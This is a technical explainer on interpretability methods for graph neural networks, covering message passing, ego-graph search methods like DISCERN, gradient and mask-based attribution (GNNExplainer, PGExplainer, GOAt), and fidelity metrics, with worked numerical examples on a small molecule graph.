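# Explaining graph neural networks with ego-graphs found by search

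## How a graph neural network represents the surroundings of a node

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the vectors of the node's neighbours. Researchers use GNNs to classify data such as molecules, documents in citation networks and brain scans. From the intermediate vectors alone, a person can hardly tell which features of the graph a prediction rests on. One family of explanation methods picks a target, such as a set of neurons that fire together, and searches for a small graph whose vector matches it. How much a match can establish depends on which information about the graph the vector preserves.

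A graph consists of nodes and edges between pairs of nodes. In a labelled graph, each node has a label from a fixed list. Molecules fit this form well, with atoms as nodes, bonds as edges, and each atom's chemical element as its label.

Two common tasks for GNNs are node classification and graph classification. In node classification, the network assigns a class to individual nodes, often within one large graph. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses citation networks such as Cora, which has 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. The task was to sort the documents into seven classes after training on only 20 class labels per class. In graph classification, each input is a whole graph, and the network outputs one class for all of it. The Mutagen dataset contains 4,337 molecules, averaging about 30 atoms each, and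 the class records whether the molecule is mutagenic. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) uses Mutagen and five other datasets to test DISCERN, a method that builds a small graph to represent a group of neurons.

### Message passing

Each node starts with an input vector. For an atom this is usually a one-hot vector, which has one component per chemical element, set to 1 for the atom's own element and 0 for the others. Each layer of the network then carries out one round of message passing. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020), in *Let's Agree to Degree*, break a round into a message step and an update step. For each neighbour $w$ of a node $v$, a message function computes a message vector from the current vectors of $v$ and $w$. The layer adds up these messages, and an update function combines the sum with the current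 vector of $v$ to produce the embedding of $v$ at that layer. All nodes share the same functions and trained weights.

Each round moves information by one edge. After the first layer, the embedding of an atom depends on its own label and on its neighbours. The second layer combines first-layer embeddings, and those of the neighbours already depend on atoms two bonds away. In general, the embedding at layer $\ell$ depends only on nodes up to $\ell$ steps away. These nodes and the edges among them form the ego-graph of radius $\ell$ around the central node. A three-layer network summarises the surroundings of each atom up to three bonds away, however large the molecule is.

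The papers on DISCERN use the graph convolutional layer of Kipf and Welling. For a graph whose edges all have weight 1, it is

$$h_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_\ell \sum_{w \in N(v)} \frac{h_w^{\ell-1}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{\ell}$ is the embedding of node $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ is a matrix of trained weights. $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ and also $v$ itself, and the degree $d_v$ is the number of nodes in $N(v)$, so an atom with two neighbours has degree 3. ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Kipf and Welling chose this normalisation because repeated use of an earlier version of the layer could make the numbers unstable. (The DISCERN papers print $h_v$ inside the sum where $h_w$ belongs. Taken literally, their formula would use no neighbour's label at all.)

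### A worked example

Graph A represents ethylamine without its hydrogens. Its central carbon atom is bonded to another carbon and a nitrogen, which are not bonded to each other. The input vectors are (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for nitrogen. The central atom has degree 3 and each of the others has degree 2, and these degrees determine the coefficients in the sum for the central atom.

| Atom | Input vector | Degree | Coefficient $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$ |
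|---|---|---|---|
| Central carbon | (1, 0) | 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Neighbouring carbon | (1, 0) | 2 | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |
| Neighbouring nitrogen | (0, 1) | 2 | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

The two carbons together contribute about 0.74 to the first component of the sum, and the nitrogen contributes about 0.41 to the second. Suppose the weight matrix $W$ has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then

$$W\begin{pmatrix}0.74\\0.41\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.15\\0.33\\-0.33\end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_v \approx (1.15,\ 0.33,\ 0)$$

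because ReLU sets the last component to zero.

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, reduce such an embedding to its activation pattern, a binary vector with a 1 for each component above zero and a 0 for each other component. For the central atom of graph A, the pattern is (1, 1, 0). The reduction makes sense because a component at zero adds nothing to the next layer, but it discards the sizes of the components, so 1.15 and 0.33 count alike. A component above zero also may not matter to the prediction, because its weights in later layers may be close to zero or its effects may cancel out.

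The claim that only the ego-graph matters has a small exception. A neighbour's coefficient depends on its degree, which includes bonds that lead out of the ego-graph. If graph A sits inside a larger molecule where the nitrogen has one more neighbour, the nitrogen's degree rises to 3, its coefficient falls to 0.33, and the embedding of the central carbon becomes about (1.07, 0.41, 0). Geerts and colleagues describe networks of this type as up to one step ahead of networks without degree information, since the degrees are available from the start. The embedding at layer $\ell$ therefore depends on the ego-graph of radius $\ell$ and on the degrees of the nodes at its edge. Any method that cuts an ego-graph out of a molecule or builds one from scratch produces a graph without outside bonds, so the embedding can shift slightly, although the activation pattern stays the same in this example.

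### From node vectors to a prediction

In node classification, the last layer can produce the prediction directly. It outputs one score per class for each node, and the softmax function turns each node's scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

For graph classification, a pooling operation then merges the node embeddings into a single vector, because molecules differ in their number of atoms and the classifier needs an input of fixed length. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, list the mean, the sum and the maximum of each component over all nodes as the usual choices. In graph A, the neighbouring carbon has the embedding (0.91, 0.91, 0) and the nitrogen has (0.91, 0, 0.09). The sum over the three atoms is about (2.97, 1.24, 0.09), the mean is (0.99, 0.41, 0.03) and the maximum is (1.15, 0.91, 0.09). Fully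 connected layers then take the pooled vector as input, and a softmax gives the class probabilities.

Pooling discards which node a feature came from. The third component of the maximum comes from the nitrogen, but the pooled vector doesn't include that information. To connect a prediction with particular atoms, a method has to go back to the node embeddings or the input graph.

### Different graphs with the same vector

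Different graphs can produce the same vector, which complicates the search for a graph that matches a given one. This is easiest to see with the activation pattern. If we add a bond between the two outer atoms of graph A, all three atoms have degree 3, every coefficient is 1/3, and the embedding of the central carbon becomes (1, 0.33, 0). The activation pattern is still (1, 1, 0), so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish the open chain from the triangle.

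Exact embeddings can also coincide. We can build a six-atom graph from graph A by replacing each atom with two bonded copies, and bonding copies of different atoms wherever the originals were bonded. Every degree doubles, so each coefficient halves. The sum has twice as many terms, so the central carbon's embedding stays exactly the same. The same cancellation happens in every further layer. But the central carbon now has five neighbours, which ordinary organic chemistry rules out.

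The normalisation is partly responsible for this collision. The standard test for comparison is the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which gives each node a colour based on its label, then recolours it in each round based on its own colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. It separates the two central carbons after one round because one has two neighbours and the other has five. Geerts and colleagues prove that the plain graph convolutional layer cannot in general reproduce the test, and that adding a trainable trade-off between a node's own features and those of its neighbours fixes this.

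Better layers improve message-passing networks only up to a limit. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that these networks can distinguish at most the graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test distinguishes, and the test cannot distinguish some real molecules. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, both with the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. If the two molecules belong to different classes, no choice of weights lets a message-passing network classify both correctly. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) separates the pair with a fairly simple program that measures how many shortest paths run along each bond. This number is very high for the bond between the rings of bicyclopentyl.

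Message passing has this blind spot because it unrolls a graph into a tree. The central node is the root, its neighbours form the next level, their neighbours the level below, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes this computation tree as the most that an embedding can contain. An atom on a ring appears in the tree several times, reached by different routes, and nothing marks the copies as the same atom. A ring of five identical atoms and a ring of six therefore unroll into the same tree. In general, message-passing networks cannot determine the length of the shortest cycle in a graph, the number of cycles, or whether some group of $k$ nodes all have edges to one another.

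The Weisfeiler-Lehman test separates two graphs drawn at random from all graphs on $n$ nodes with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. But molecules are far from random graphs. They have few elements, low degrees and many repeated rings, and their ego-graphs are small. A search also usually accepts a near match to a vector or a pattern, and many more graphs are near matches than have exactly equal embeddings. A matching graph shows one way to produce the target, but it does not show that the training data contain that graph or that the network depends on every bond in it.

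### What there is to explain

The matrix $W$ is small enough that we can work out what each component measures. The second row subtracts nitrogen from carbon, so the second component fires when carbon outweighs nitrogen around the atom, and the third fires in the opposite case. We can't read trained networks this way. Those in the DISCERN papers have three layers with 20 components each, which permits over a million activation patterns per layer, and the inputs to the second and third layers are already mixtures. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot easily interpret their activation rules, which pair a set of components that fire together with a class, so they look for a graph to go with each rule. A chemist who sees a nitrogen atom with two oxygens can recognise a nitro group and compare it with what chemists know about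 mutagens.

An instance-level explanation of a GNN covers a single prediction, such as why the network classified a particular molecule as mutagenic. It is usually a mask, the part of the input graph that counts as important, and many methods compute it from gradients or from the effect of changing the input. A model-level explanation covers the network's behaviour over many inputs, such as which structures tend to lead to the class "mutagenic". An ego-graph for a hidden activation pattern is a model-level explanation, since the same pattern can occur in hundreds of molecules. It can also provide an instance-level explanation if someone finds the atoms that produce the pattern in a particular molecule and uses them as the mask.

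Methods that explain by searching for graphs differ in three choices, one of which is the target of the search. The target can be an activation rule from a hidden layer, a prototype vector that the network learned during training, or the output score of a class. Using a hidden target gives information about an intermediate step, but doesn't show how much that step contributes to the prediction. An output score is tied to the prediction by definition, but doesn't show the steps before it.

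The candidate graphs matter just as much, because of the collisions above. Graph A and its doubled version have the same embedding, so no target in the embedding space can separate them. Choosing between them requires restricting the candidates or adding a separate penalty for unlikely graphs. SubgraphX, the method of *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), makes its candidates by removing nodes from the input, which guarantees that every fragment occurs in at least one real graph. Other methods pick from the ego-graphs in a dataset. DISCERN builds new graphs edge by edge. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues added a realism score to keep these graphs close to the data, because a graph can match a rule closely and still look nothing like the dataset.

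A method can score every ego-graph in a dataset of moderate size. The number of graphs that can be built from a handful of elements grows too fast to score them all, so DISCERN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends partial graphs and scores each branch by completing it at random. SubgraphX uses the same technique to choose which nodes to remove. Other methods train a second network to generate the graphs. Neither tree search nor a generator network guarantees the best match, so when the resulting graph fits the target badly, the cause may be that no better graph exists or that the search missed it.

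## Gradient and perturbation attribution on graphs

An attribution method takes a trained network and one input graph, and computes a score for each node, edge or feature of that graph. The parts with the highest scores form the mask. Attribution therefore gives instance-level explanations, and it can only identify parts of the input. It is the main alternative to searching for an ego-graph.

### Scores from gradients

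Suppose $f$ is the output to explain, such as the score of the class "mutagenic". If one input component $x_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about $\delta\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Gradient saliency scores $x_i$ by the absolute value of this derivative. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) scores a node with several input components by the squared length of the gradient of $f$ with respect to those components.

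Saliency measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change. To estimate how much $x_i$ contributed, we can ask what happens when it falls to zero, which means setting $\delta = -x_i$:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;\approx\; x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient-times-input score. It is accurate only to the extent that $f$ is linear between $x_i$ and zero.

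Graph A, the three heavy atoms of ethylamine, shows the difference. The second component of its central carbon is 0.33 and measures how far carbon outweighs nitrogen. The scores for that component follow, where saliency is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

| Atom | Input vector | Gradient | Saliency | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central carbon | (1, 0) | (0.33, −0.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
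| Neighbouring carbon | (1, 0) | (0.41, −0.41) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Neighbouring nitrogen | (0, 1) | (0.41, −0.41) | 0.82 | −0.41 |

Saliency gives the neighbouring carbon and the nitrogen the same score, although one raises the component and the other lowers it. Gradient times input distinguishes the two, and its three scores add up to the component's value, 0.33. The sum matches because the component is above zero and the layer has no constant term, so the output is exactly linear around this input.

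Other variants change how the gradient travels backwards. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes guided backpropagation as passing only positive contributions back through each ReLU. This concentrates the scores on features that increase the output and hides those that decrease it.

An edge in a citation network often has no features, and Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that such an edge receives no gradient, even though its presence is informative. The usual remedy is to treat the adjacency matrix as an input. Each edge gets a weight $\omega_{ij}$, equal to 1 in the original graph, and its score is $\partial f/\partial \omega_{ij}$. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) compares this edge gradient with occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, which deletes the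 edge, runs the network again and records the change in the output. Occlusion needs one run of the network per edge, while a single backward pass gives all the edge gradients.

### Inputs that matter but have no gradient

The third component of the central carbon measures nitrogen minus carbon. Its value before the ReLU is −0.33, so the ReLU outputs zero. A small change to any atom leaves the output at zero, so every gradient is zero. But if we set the neighbouring carbon's input vector to (0, 0), the value before the ReLU rises to about 0.07 and the output becomes positive. That carbon was helping to keep the output at zero, which its gradient doesn't show.

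The gradient can also be zero at the top of a unit's range. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of zero, although the entire output depends on it.

Integrated gradients was designed for this problem. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, usually all zeros, to the actual input. Here the gradient is 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and 0 afterwards, so the total is 1, which is correct. However, the method doesn't help with the third component of graph A. As all three atoms are scaled down together, the sum before the ReLU stays below zero along the whole path, so every atom still scores zero.

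Such flat outputs are easy to build into a realistic network. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern, and found no errors on millions of real molecules. Because they know each network's rule, they know which atoms a correct explanation should contain. They gave each network two alternative final steps, either a maximum over atoms or a formula like the flat function above, which makes the output always exactly 0 or 1. With the maximum, saliency and gradient times input did well, except that when a molecule had two copies of the pattern, they gave scores to only one. With the flat output, both methods failed, while integrated gradients improved and ranked the atoms perfectly on most of the 14 patterns.

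### Relevance propagation

Decomposition methods divide the output's value among the input features instead of measuring its slope. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the input features' scores, which can be negative, add up to $f(x)$.

Baldassarre and Azizpour compared saliency and relevance propagation on a toy problem in which sick people infect their neighbours unless the contact is virtual or the neighbour is immune. When a healthy person became infected, saliency gave a high score to that person's own initial state, because being more sick at the start would mean being more sick at the end. Relevance propagation assigned a negative share to the person's own health and positive shares to the sick neighbour and the non-virtual contact, which is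 closer to how people describe an infection. However, a second sick neighbour received no share, because the network took a maximum over neighbours and only one of them could contribute.

Relevance propagation is closer to gradient methods than it looks. He and colleagues note that for a network with one linear layer, the simplest form of relevance propagation, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the same scores. In deeper networks, relevance propagation can also score whole walks through the graph, from an atom through its neighbours to the output. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but He and colleagues found the best-scoring walk exactly with a standard longest-path algorithm. In a version of the infection task, this method recovered 99% of the true infection paths, against 91% for an earlier approximation.

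### GNNExplainer: learning a mask for one input

Scoring edges one at a time misses cases where edges matter jointly. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, give the example of an edge that matters only because another path closes a cycle with it. Their method looks for a whole subgraph $G_S$ that accounts for the prediction. They define the best one as the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$ (node features are left out here for brevity):

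$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when the class probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has probability 1. $H(Y)$ is fixed after training, so the task is to find a small subgraph on which the network's prediction has the lowest possible entropy.

Taken literally, this objective can give the same score to a subgraph that preserves the network's prediction and one that reverses it. Subgraphs with class probabilities (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) both have an entropy of about 0.2, even though the predicted class differs. Ying and colleagues instead optimise the cross-entropy $-\log P(\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the class to explain. If that is the first class, the cross-entropy is 0.05 for the first subgraph and 3.0 for the second.

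The next obstacle is that there are too many subgraphs to test one by one. A molecule with 30 bonds has over a billion subsets of bonds. GNNExplainer therefore lets each edge take any weight between 0 and 1. It stores one free number $M_{ij}$ per edge and passes it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number into that range. The network then runs on the weighted graph $A \odot \sigma(M)$, the adjacency matrix multiplied entry by entry by these weights. Ying and colleagues justify this by treating each weight as the probability that an edge belongs to the subgraph, so the network runs once on the average graph instead of many times on randomly drawn graphs. Their derivation assumes that the network is a convex function. They acknowledge that this is false and rely on experiments to support the claim that the results are good anyway.

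Without further terms, nothing would stop the mask from keeping every edge. Common implementations, as He and colleagues write them out, add two penalties:

$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \sigma(M_{ij}) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j)} H\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big)$$

The size penalty, with strength $\alpha$, increases with the total weight of the edges. The entropy penalty, with strength $\beta$, is larger for edge weights further from 0 and 1. An edge's entropy is 0.69 at a weight of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9, and zero at 0 or 1.

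From there the procedure is ordinary gradient descent:

1. Run the network on the weighted graph and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every $M_{ij}$ and take a small step downhill, leaving the network's own weights alone.
3. Repeat for 100 to 300 rounds.
4. Choose the highest threshold that leaves a subgraph of the desired size, delete the edges below it, and keep the connected piece around the node (for a whole graph, the largest piece).

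The user sets the desired size. Ying and colleagues set it to 10 on real data and to the size of the planted pattern on synthetic data, which gives the method substantial information about the correct answer. On four synthetic datasets, their method beat a gradient baseline and an attention-weight baseline by 17.1% on average.

### PGExplainer: one network for many masks

GNNExplainer starts from nothing for each new input. With thousands of molecules that is slow, and two similar molecules can end up with quite different masks. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keep the objective but stop treating the mask values as free numbers. In PGExplainer a small second network computes them from the embeddings that the GNN has already produced:

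$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i;\, z_j])$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the final embeddings of the edge's two endpoints, concatenated into one vector, and $\omega_{ij}$ is a raw score that can be any real number. In node classification, the input also includes the embedding of the node being explained, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another.

During training, PGExplainer draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes the edge's weight from it:

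$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With $\omega_{ij} = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the weight is 0.28 at $\tau = 1$ and below 0.001 at $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the edge is either included, with probability 0.88, or left out. For any $\tau$ above zero, the formula has a usable gradient, so Luo and colleagues can train the second network by gradient descent on the cross-entropy over many input graphs together, with the same size and entropy penalties. Explaining a new graph then takes one pass through the trained network. They measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer and up to 24.7% better agreement with known patterns in graph classification.

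Because PGExplainer scores every edge with the same network, two edges whose ends have the same final embeddings must get the same score, whatever role they play in earlier layers. In the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues, many atoms that belong to the pattern have a final embedding of zero because they are no longer needed after an early layer. PGExplainer cannot distinguish those atoms from irrelevant ones. Luo and colleagues describe the method as having a global view of the GNN, and the shared network does learn from many graphs, but each mask it produces explains only one input.

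### What varies, and how a method finds the best

Surveys and benchmarks tend to sort these methods into families. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of molecules, separates gradient-based from perturbation-based methods, and He and colleagues list GNNExplainer under perturbation. These families can overlap, because a method can perturb the input graph and use gradient descent to find the best perturbation. GNNExplainer does both, so it belongs under both headings.

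Methods that search for graphs require the same care. They can change the optimiser, by replacing gradient descent with tree search, or the target, by replacing the class probability with a hidden activation rule, or both.

| Method | Candidates | Target | How it reaches a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Input graph without one edge | Output score | Tries every edge |
| GNNExplainer | Input graph with weighted edges | Probability of the predicted class | Gradient descent for each input |
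| PGExplainer | Input graph with weighted edges | Probability of the predicted class | Gradient descent on a shared network |
| SubgraphX | Parts of the input graph | Contribution to the output score | Monte Carlo tree search |
| DISCERN | New graphs, built edge by edge | Activation rule | Monte Carlo tree search |

SubgraphX has a similar kind of target to GNNExplainer and the same kind of optimiser as DISCERN. One could also learn a soft mask by gradient descent so that the masked graph's embedding matches a chosen vector, or run a tree search with GNNExplainer's loss. If DISCERN gives a better explanation than GNNExplainer in some test, the cause could be the hidden target, the tree search or the freedom to build new graphs, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

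He and colleagues show that the optimiser explains much of GNNExplainer's behaviour. If raising an edge's weight increases the output at every value between 0 and 1, the best weight is 1, and if it always decreases the output, the best weight is 0. In that case GNNExplainer reproduces only the sign of the edge gradient. They tested this with a baseline that gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is positive and a 0 otherwise. The cosine similarity between the baseline and GNNExplainer's mask was 0.998 on a one-layer network that compares a node's red and blue neighbours, and 0.85 on a four-layer network for the infection task. The mask also loses information that the gradient contains, because edges that count against the prediction and edges that are irrelevant both end up near zero. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovers the negative evidence.

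### Half an edge

Ying and colleagues argued that gradients are poorly suited to graphs because an edge is either present or absent, and the gradient with respect to an adjacency matrix entry can be very large over a very small interval. Its value at 1 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of deleting the edge. This objection to edge gradients is partly valid, but it is an odd argument for GNNExplainer, which computes gradients with respect to the same entries at every step. GNNExplainer differs in that it follows the gradient across a range of values instead of using it at only one point.

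A GNN layer does arithmetic on real numbers, so it can handle a fractional edge by multiplying the edge's message by the edge's weight. In a graph convolutional network, the weight can also count toward the node degrees. For example, we can lower the weight of the bond between carbon and nitrogen in graph A and recompute the degrees from the weighted graph.

| Weight of the C–N bond | Degree of central carbon | Degree of nitrogen | Second component of central carbon |
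|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

Removing the bond raises the component by 0.67. The edge gradient at weight 1 is −0.42, which predicts a rise of 0.42, so it gets the direction right but underestimates the size by more than a third. Some error is normal even without degrees or ReLUs, because the same edge takes part in every layer. If a message crosses an edge in two successive layers, its contribution is proportional to $\omega^2$, which has a slope of 2 at $\omega = 1$ but falls by only 1 when the edge is removed. He and colleagues prove that in a network without ReLUs, the gradient and occlusion agree exactly once each layer has its own copy of the edge.

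In the experiments, as an edge's weight fell from 1 to 0, the gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges in node classification but for almost all edges in graph classification. The objection to gradients is therefore weak for citation networks and considerably stronger for molecules, where the gradient at weight 1 may even have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of removing an edge.

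The middle row of the table has a different problem. No molecule has a carbon of degree 2.5, so although the network's response to one is well defined, nothing in training made it meaningful. Integrated gradients has the same weakness because its path runs through fractional atoms. For one of their patterns, Matuszek and colleagues built a second network that does some redundant computation but gives identical predictions on all real inputs. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly on the original network but spread its scores over the neighbouring atoms on the second. Two networks that agree on every molecule can therefore get different explanations because they differ on inputs that no molecule produces.

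Thresholding then turns the soft mask into a subgraph, but the optimiser reduced the loss for the soft mask, not for this subgraph. Consider a node with four nitrogen neighbours and a class that needs at least two. Weights of 0.5 on the four edges add up to two, so the soft mask preserves the prediction at the lowest possible total weight. Because the weights are equal, any threshold keeps either all four edges or none, although any two would be enough. The entropy penalty discourages such ties, but if the four weights start out equal, gradient descent keeps them equal. Ying and colleagues keep all tied edges. They also set the threshold from the desired size alone, so their method does not check whether the final subgraph still gets the same prediction.

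Relaxation still has the advantage of needing less computation than an exhaustive search. For a molecule with 30 bonds, it optimizes 30 numbers over a few hundred passes through the network instead of choosing among about a billion subsets. Checking the thresholded subgraph afterwards takes one more pass. PGExplainer's low temperatures also keep the training graphs close to real subgraphs, so thresholding changes them less. The tree search in SubgraphX avoids fractional edges, but it only samples the subsets and may miss the best one. Whether thresholding or incomplete search causes the worse error depends on the network and the graph, not just on the fact that edges are discrete.

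### GOAt: dividing up the arithmetic

Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, avoid both the search and the trained mask. For a fixed input, the output of a GNN is a long sum of products of edge entries, node features and trained weights. Their toy example has three terms. With one letter for each edge entry, it is

$$y = 10\,abc + 8\,ade + 11\,bdf$$

All the edges are present, so every letter equals 1 and $y$ is 29. Removing any edge in a term sets the term to zero, so Lu and colleagues conclude that each term should be split equally among its edges. Edge $a$ gets $10/3 + 8/3 = 6$, edge $b$ gets 7, and the shares of all six edges add up to 29. Gradient times input would give $a$ the full $10 + 8 = 18$, and its scores would add up to 87, because it counts each term once for each of the term's edges.

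ReLUs would prevent the expansion, so GOAt multiplies each component by the ratio of the ReLU's output to its input. This ratio is the component's entry in the activation pattern, and it also receives a share. In a three-layer graph convolutional network with a two-layer classifier, the longest products contain four pattern entries, three edge entries and one node feature, so each gets an eighth. GOAt then divides the pattern entries' shares equally among all the edges and features that could have influenced them. This last step is a convention, because the expansion does not explain the non-linear part of the network, which is how each edge affects whether a component is active.

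Lu and colleagues criticise gradient methods for failing on flat outputs, but their method, GOAt, handles only one of the two cases above. It subtracts the shares the network would assign on an empty input, and for $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ this correction gives $x$ its full score of 1. For the silent third component of graph A, every product contains a factor of zero, so all the atoms score zero, as they do with gradients. This is less surprising given that He and colleagues show that GOAt's terms, before the adjustments for constants and activation patterns, are gradient-times-input scores along single paths through the network's neurons.

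On three graph classification datasets, GOAt had higher Fidelity+ (the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the mask) than eight other explainers at every sparsity level. It is deterministic, so repeated runs give the same result. Its main practical drawback is that someone has to derive the expansion by hand for each type of network.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

The early papers put GNNExplainer ahead of gradients and PGExplainer ahead of both, but recent comparisons differ. In a review of earlier benchmarks, He and colleagues describe saliency as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more sophisticated methods. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. Gradient times input and integrated gradients did best on one measure, the number of edges or features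 that must be changed, in order of score, before the prediction flips. GraphMask, which learns which of a network's messages are unnecessary, came last on that measure. The gradient methods typically took under a hundredth of a second per explanation. No explainer was best on everything, and for several popular ones, changing edges and features in order of score degraded the output barely faster than changing them in random order.

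This measure suits gradients, since it rewards finding the changes that most affect the output. Matuszek and colleagues instead used hand-built networks to test whether attributions agree with a known rule, and their results also favour gradients. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms best, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, with default settings, were mostly no better than chance. For one pattern, integrated gradients still ranked at least one atom wrongly in about 15% of cases. In one molecule, it scored a carbon with no effect on the output above the nitrogen of an NH₂ group that the network was detecting.

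Flat outputs probably explain part of GNNExplainer's poor result, because its mask optimiser relies on the same gradients as saliency, and where those are zero only the penalties affect the mask. Matuszek and colleagues warn strongly against using their networks as a leaderboard, and they do not establish how often such failures occur in trained networks. They tested seven methods but not GOAt, and Lu and colleagues tested eight but not integrated gradients, so neither group compared the two methods with the strongest results here.

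## What counts as a faithful explanation

The benchmarks that ranked gradient methods above learned masks tested whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the network does with its input. An explanation can also be plausible, meaning it looks right to an expert. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic whenever it has more than 30 atoms, because the mutagens in the training data happened to be large. A mask around a nitro group would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful mask would have to cover most of the molecule, and a chemist would learn little from it except that the network doesn't rely on any particular group.

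Nerini and colleagues choose to measure only whether explanations are consistent with the network's own behaviour, and leave comparison with domain knowledge to later work. That order makes sense for finding out whether a network has learned chemistry or a shortcut, since a plausible but unfaithful mask would hide the shortcut. Faithfulness is hard to measure, though, because no one knows the real reasons for a trained network's predictions, so the mask can't be compared with them.

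### Scores that delete part of the graph

The usual solution is to delete part of the input and run the network again. Let $G_i$ be one of $N$ graphs, $M_i$ its mask, and $f(\cdot)_{\hat y_i}$ the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full graph. The three most common scores are

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{\hat y_i} - f(G_i \setminus M_i)_{\hat y_i}\big]$$

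$$\text{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{\hat y_i} - f(M_i)_{\hat y_i}\big]$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{|M_i|}{|G_i|}$$

The bars in the last formula count nodes or edges. Fidelity+ is the fall in probability when the mask is missing, and Fidelity− is the fall when only the mask is left. (The DISCERN papers call them Fidelity and Infidelity.)

Suppose a model predicts the class of a 20-node graph with probability 0.9, and an explainer marks 4 of the nodes. Removing those nodes lowers the probability to 0.3, so Fidelity+ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Keeping only those nodes lowers it only slightly, to 0.8, so Fidelity− is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Sparsity, the fraction of nodes left unmarked, is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

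*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats a high Fidelity+ as a sign that the mask is necessary and a low Fidelity− as a sign that it is sufficient. A mask can be one without the other. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the class "mutagenic", a mask around one of them is sufficient, so its Fidelity− is near 0. Removing that group does not change the prediction, so Fidelity+ is also near 0. The survey also gives a combined score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which is 0.72 for the 20-node graph and close to 0 for the single nitro group.

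Neither fidelity score accounts for mask size. A mask that covers the whole graph has a Fidelity− of 0, and its Fidelity+ is the effect of deleting everything. Measuring sparsity identifies such masks, but a network that uses most of the graph has no faithful explanation with high sparsity. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) leaves sparsity out of its framework because sparsity puts conciseness before faithfulness. The paper also warns against comparing probability-based scores across networks. If a network's probabilities always lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its Fidelity+ cannot exceed 0.2, however good the masks are.

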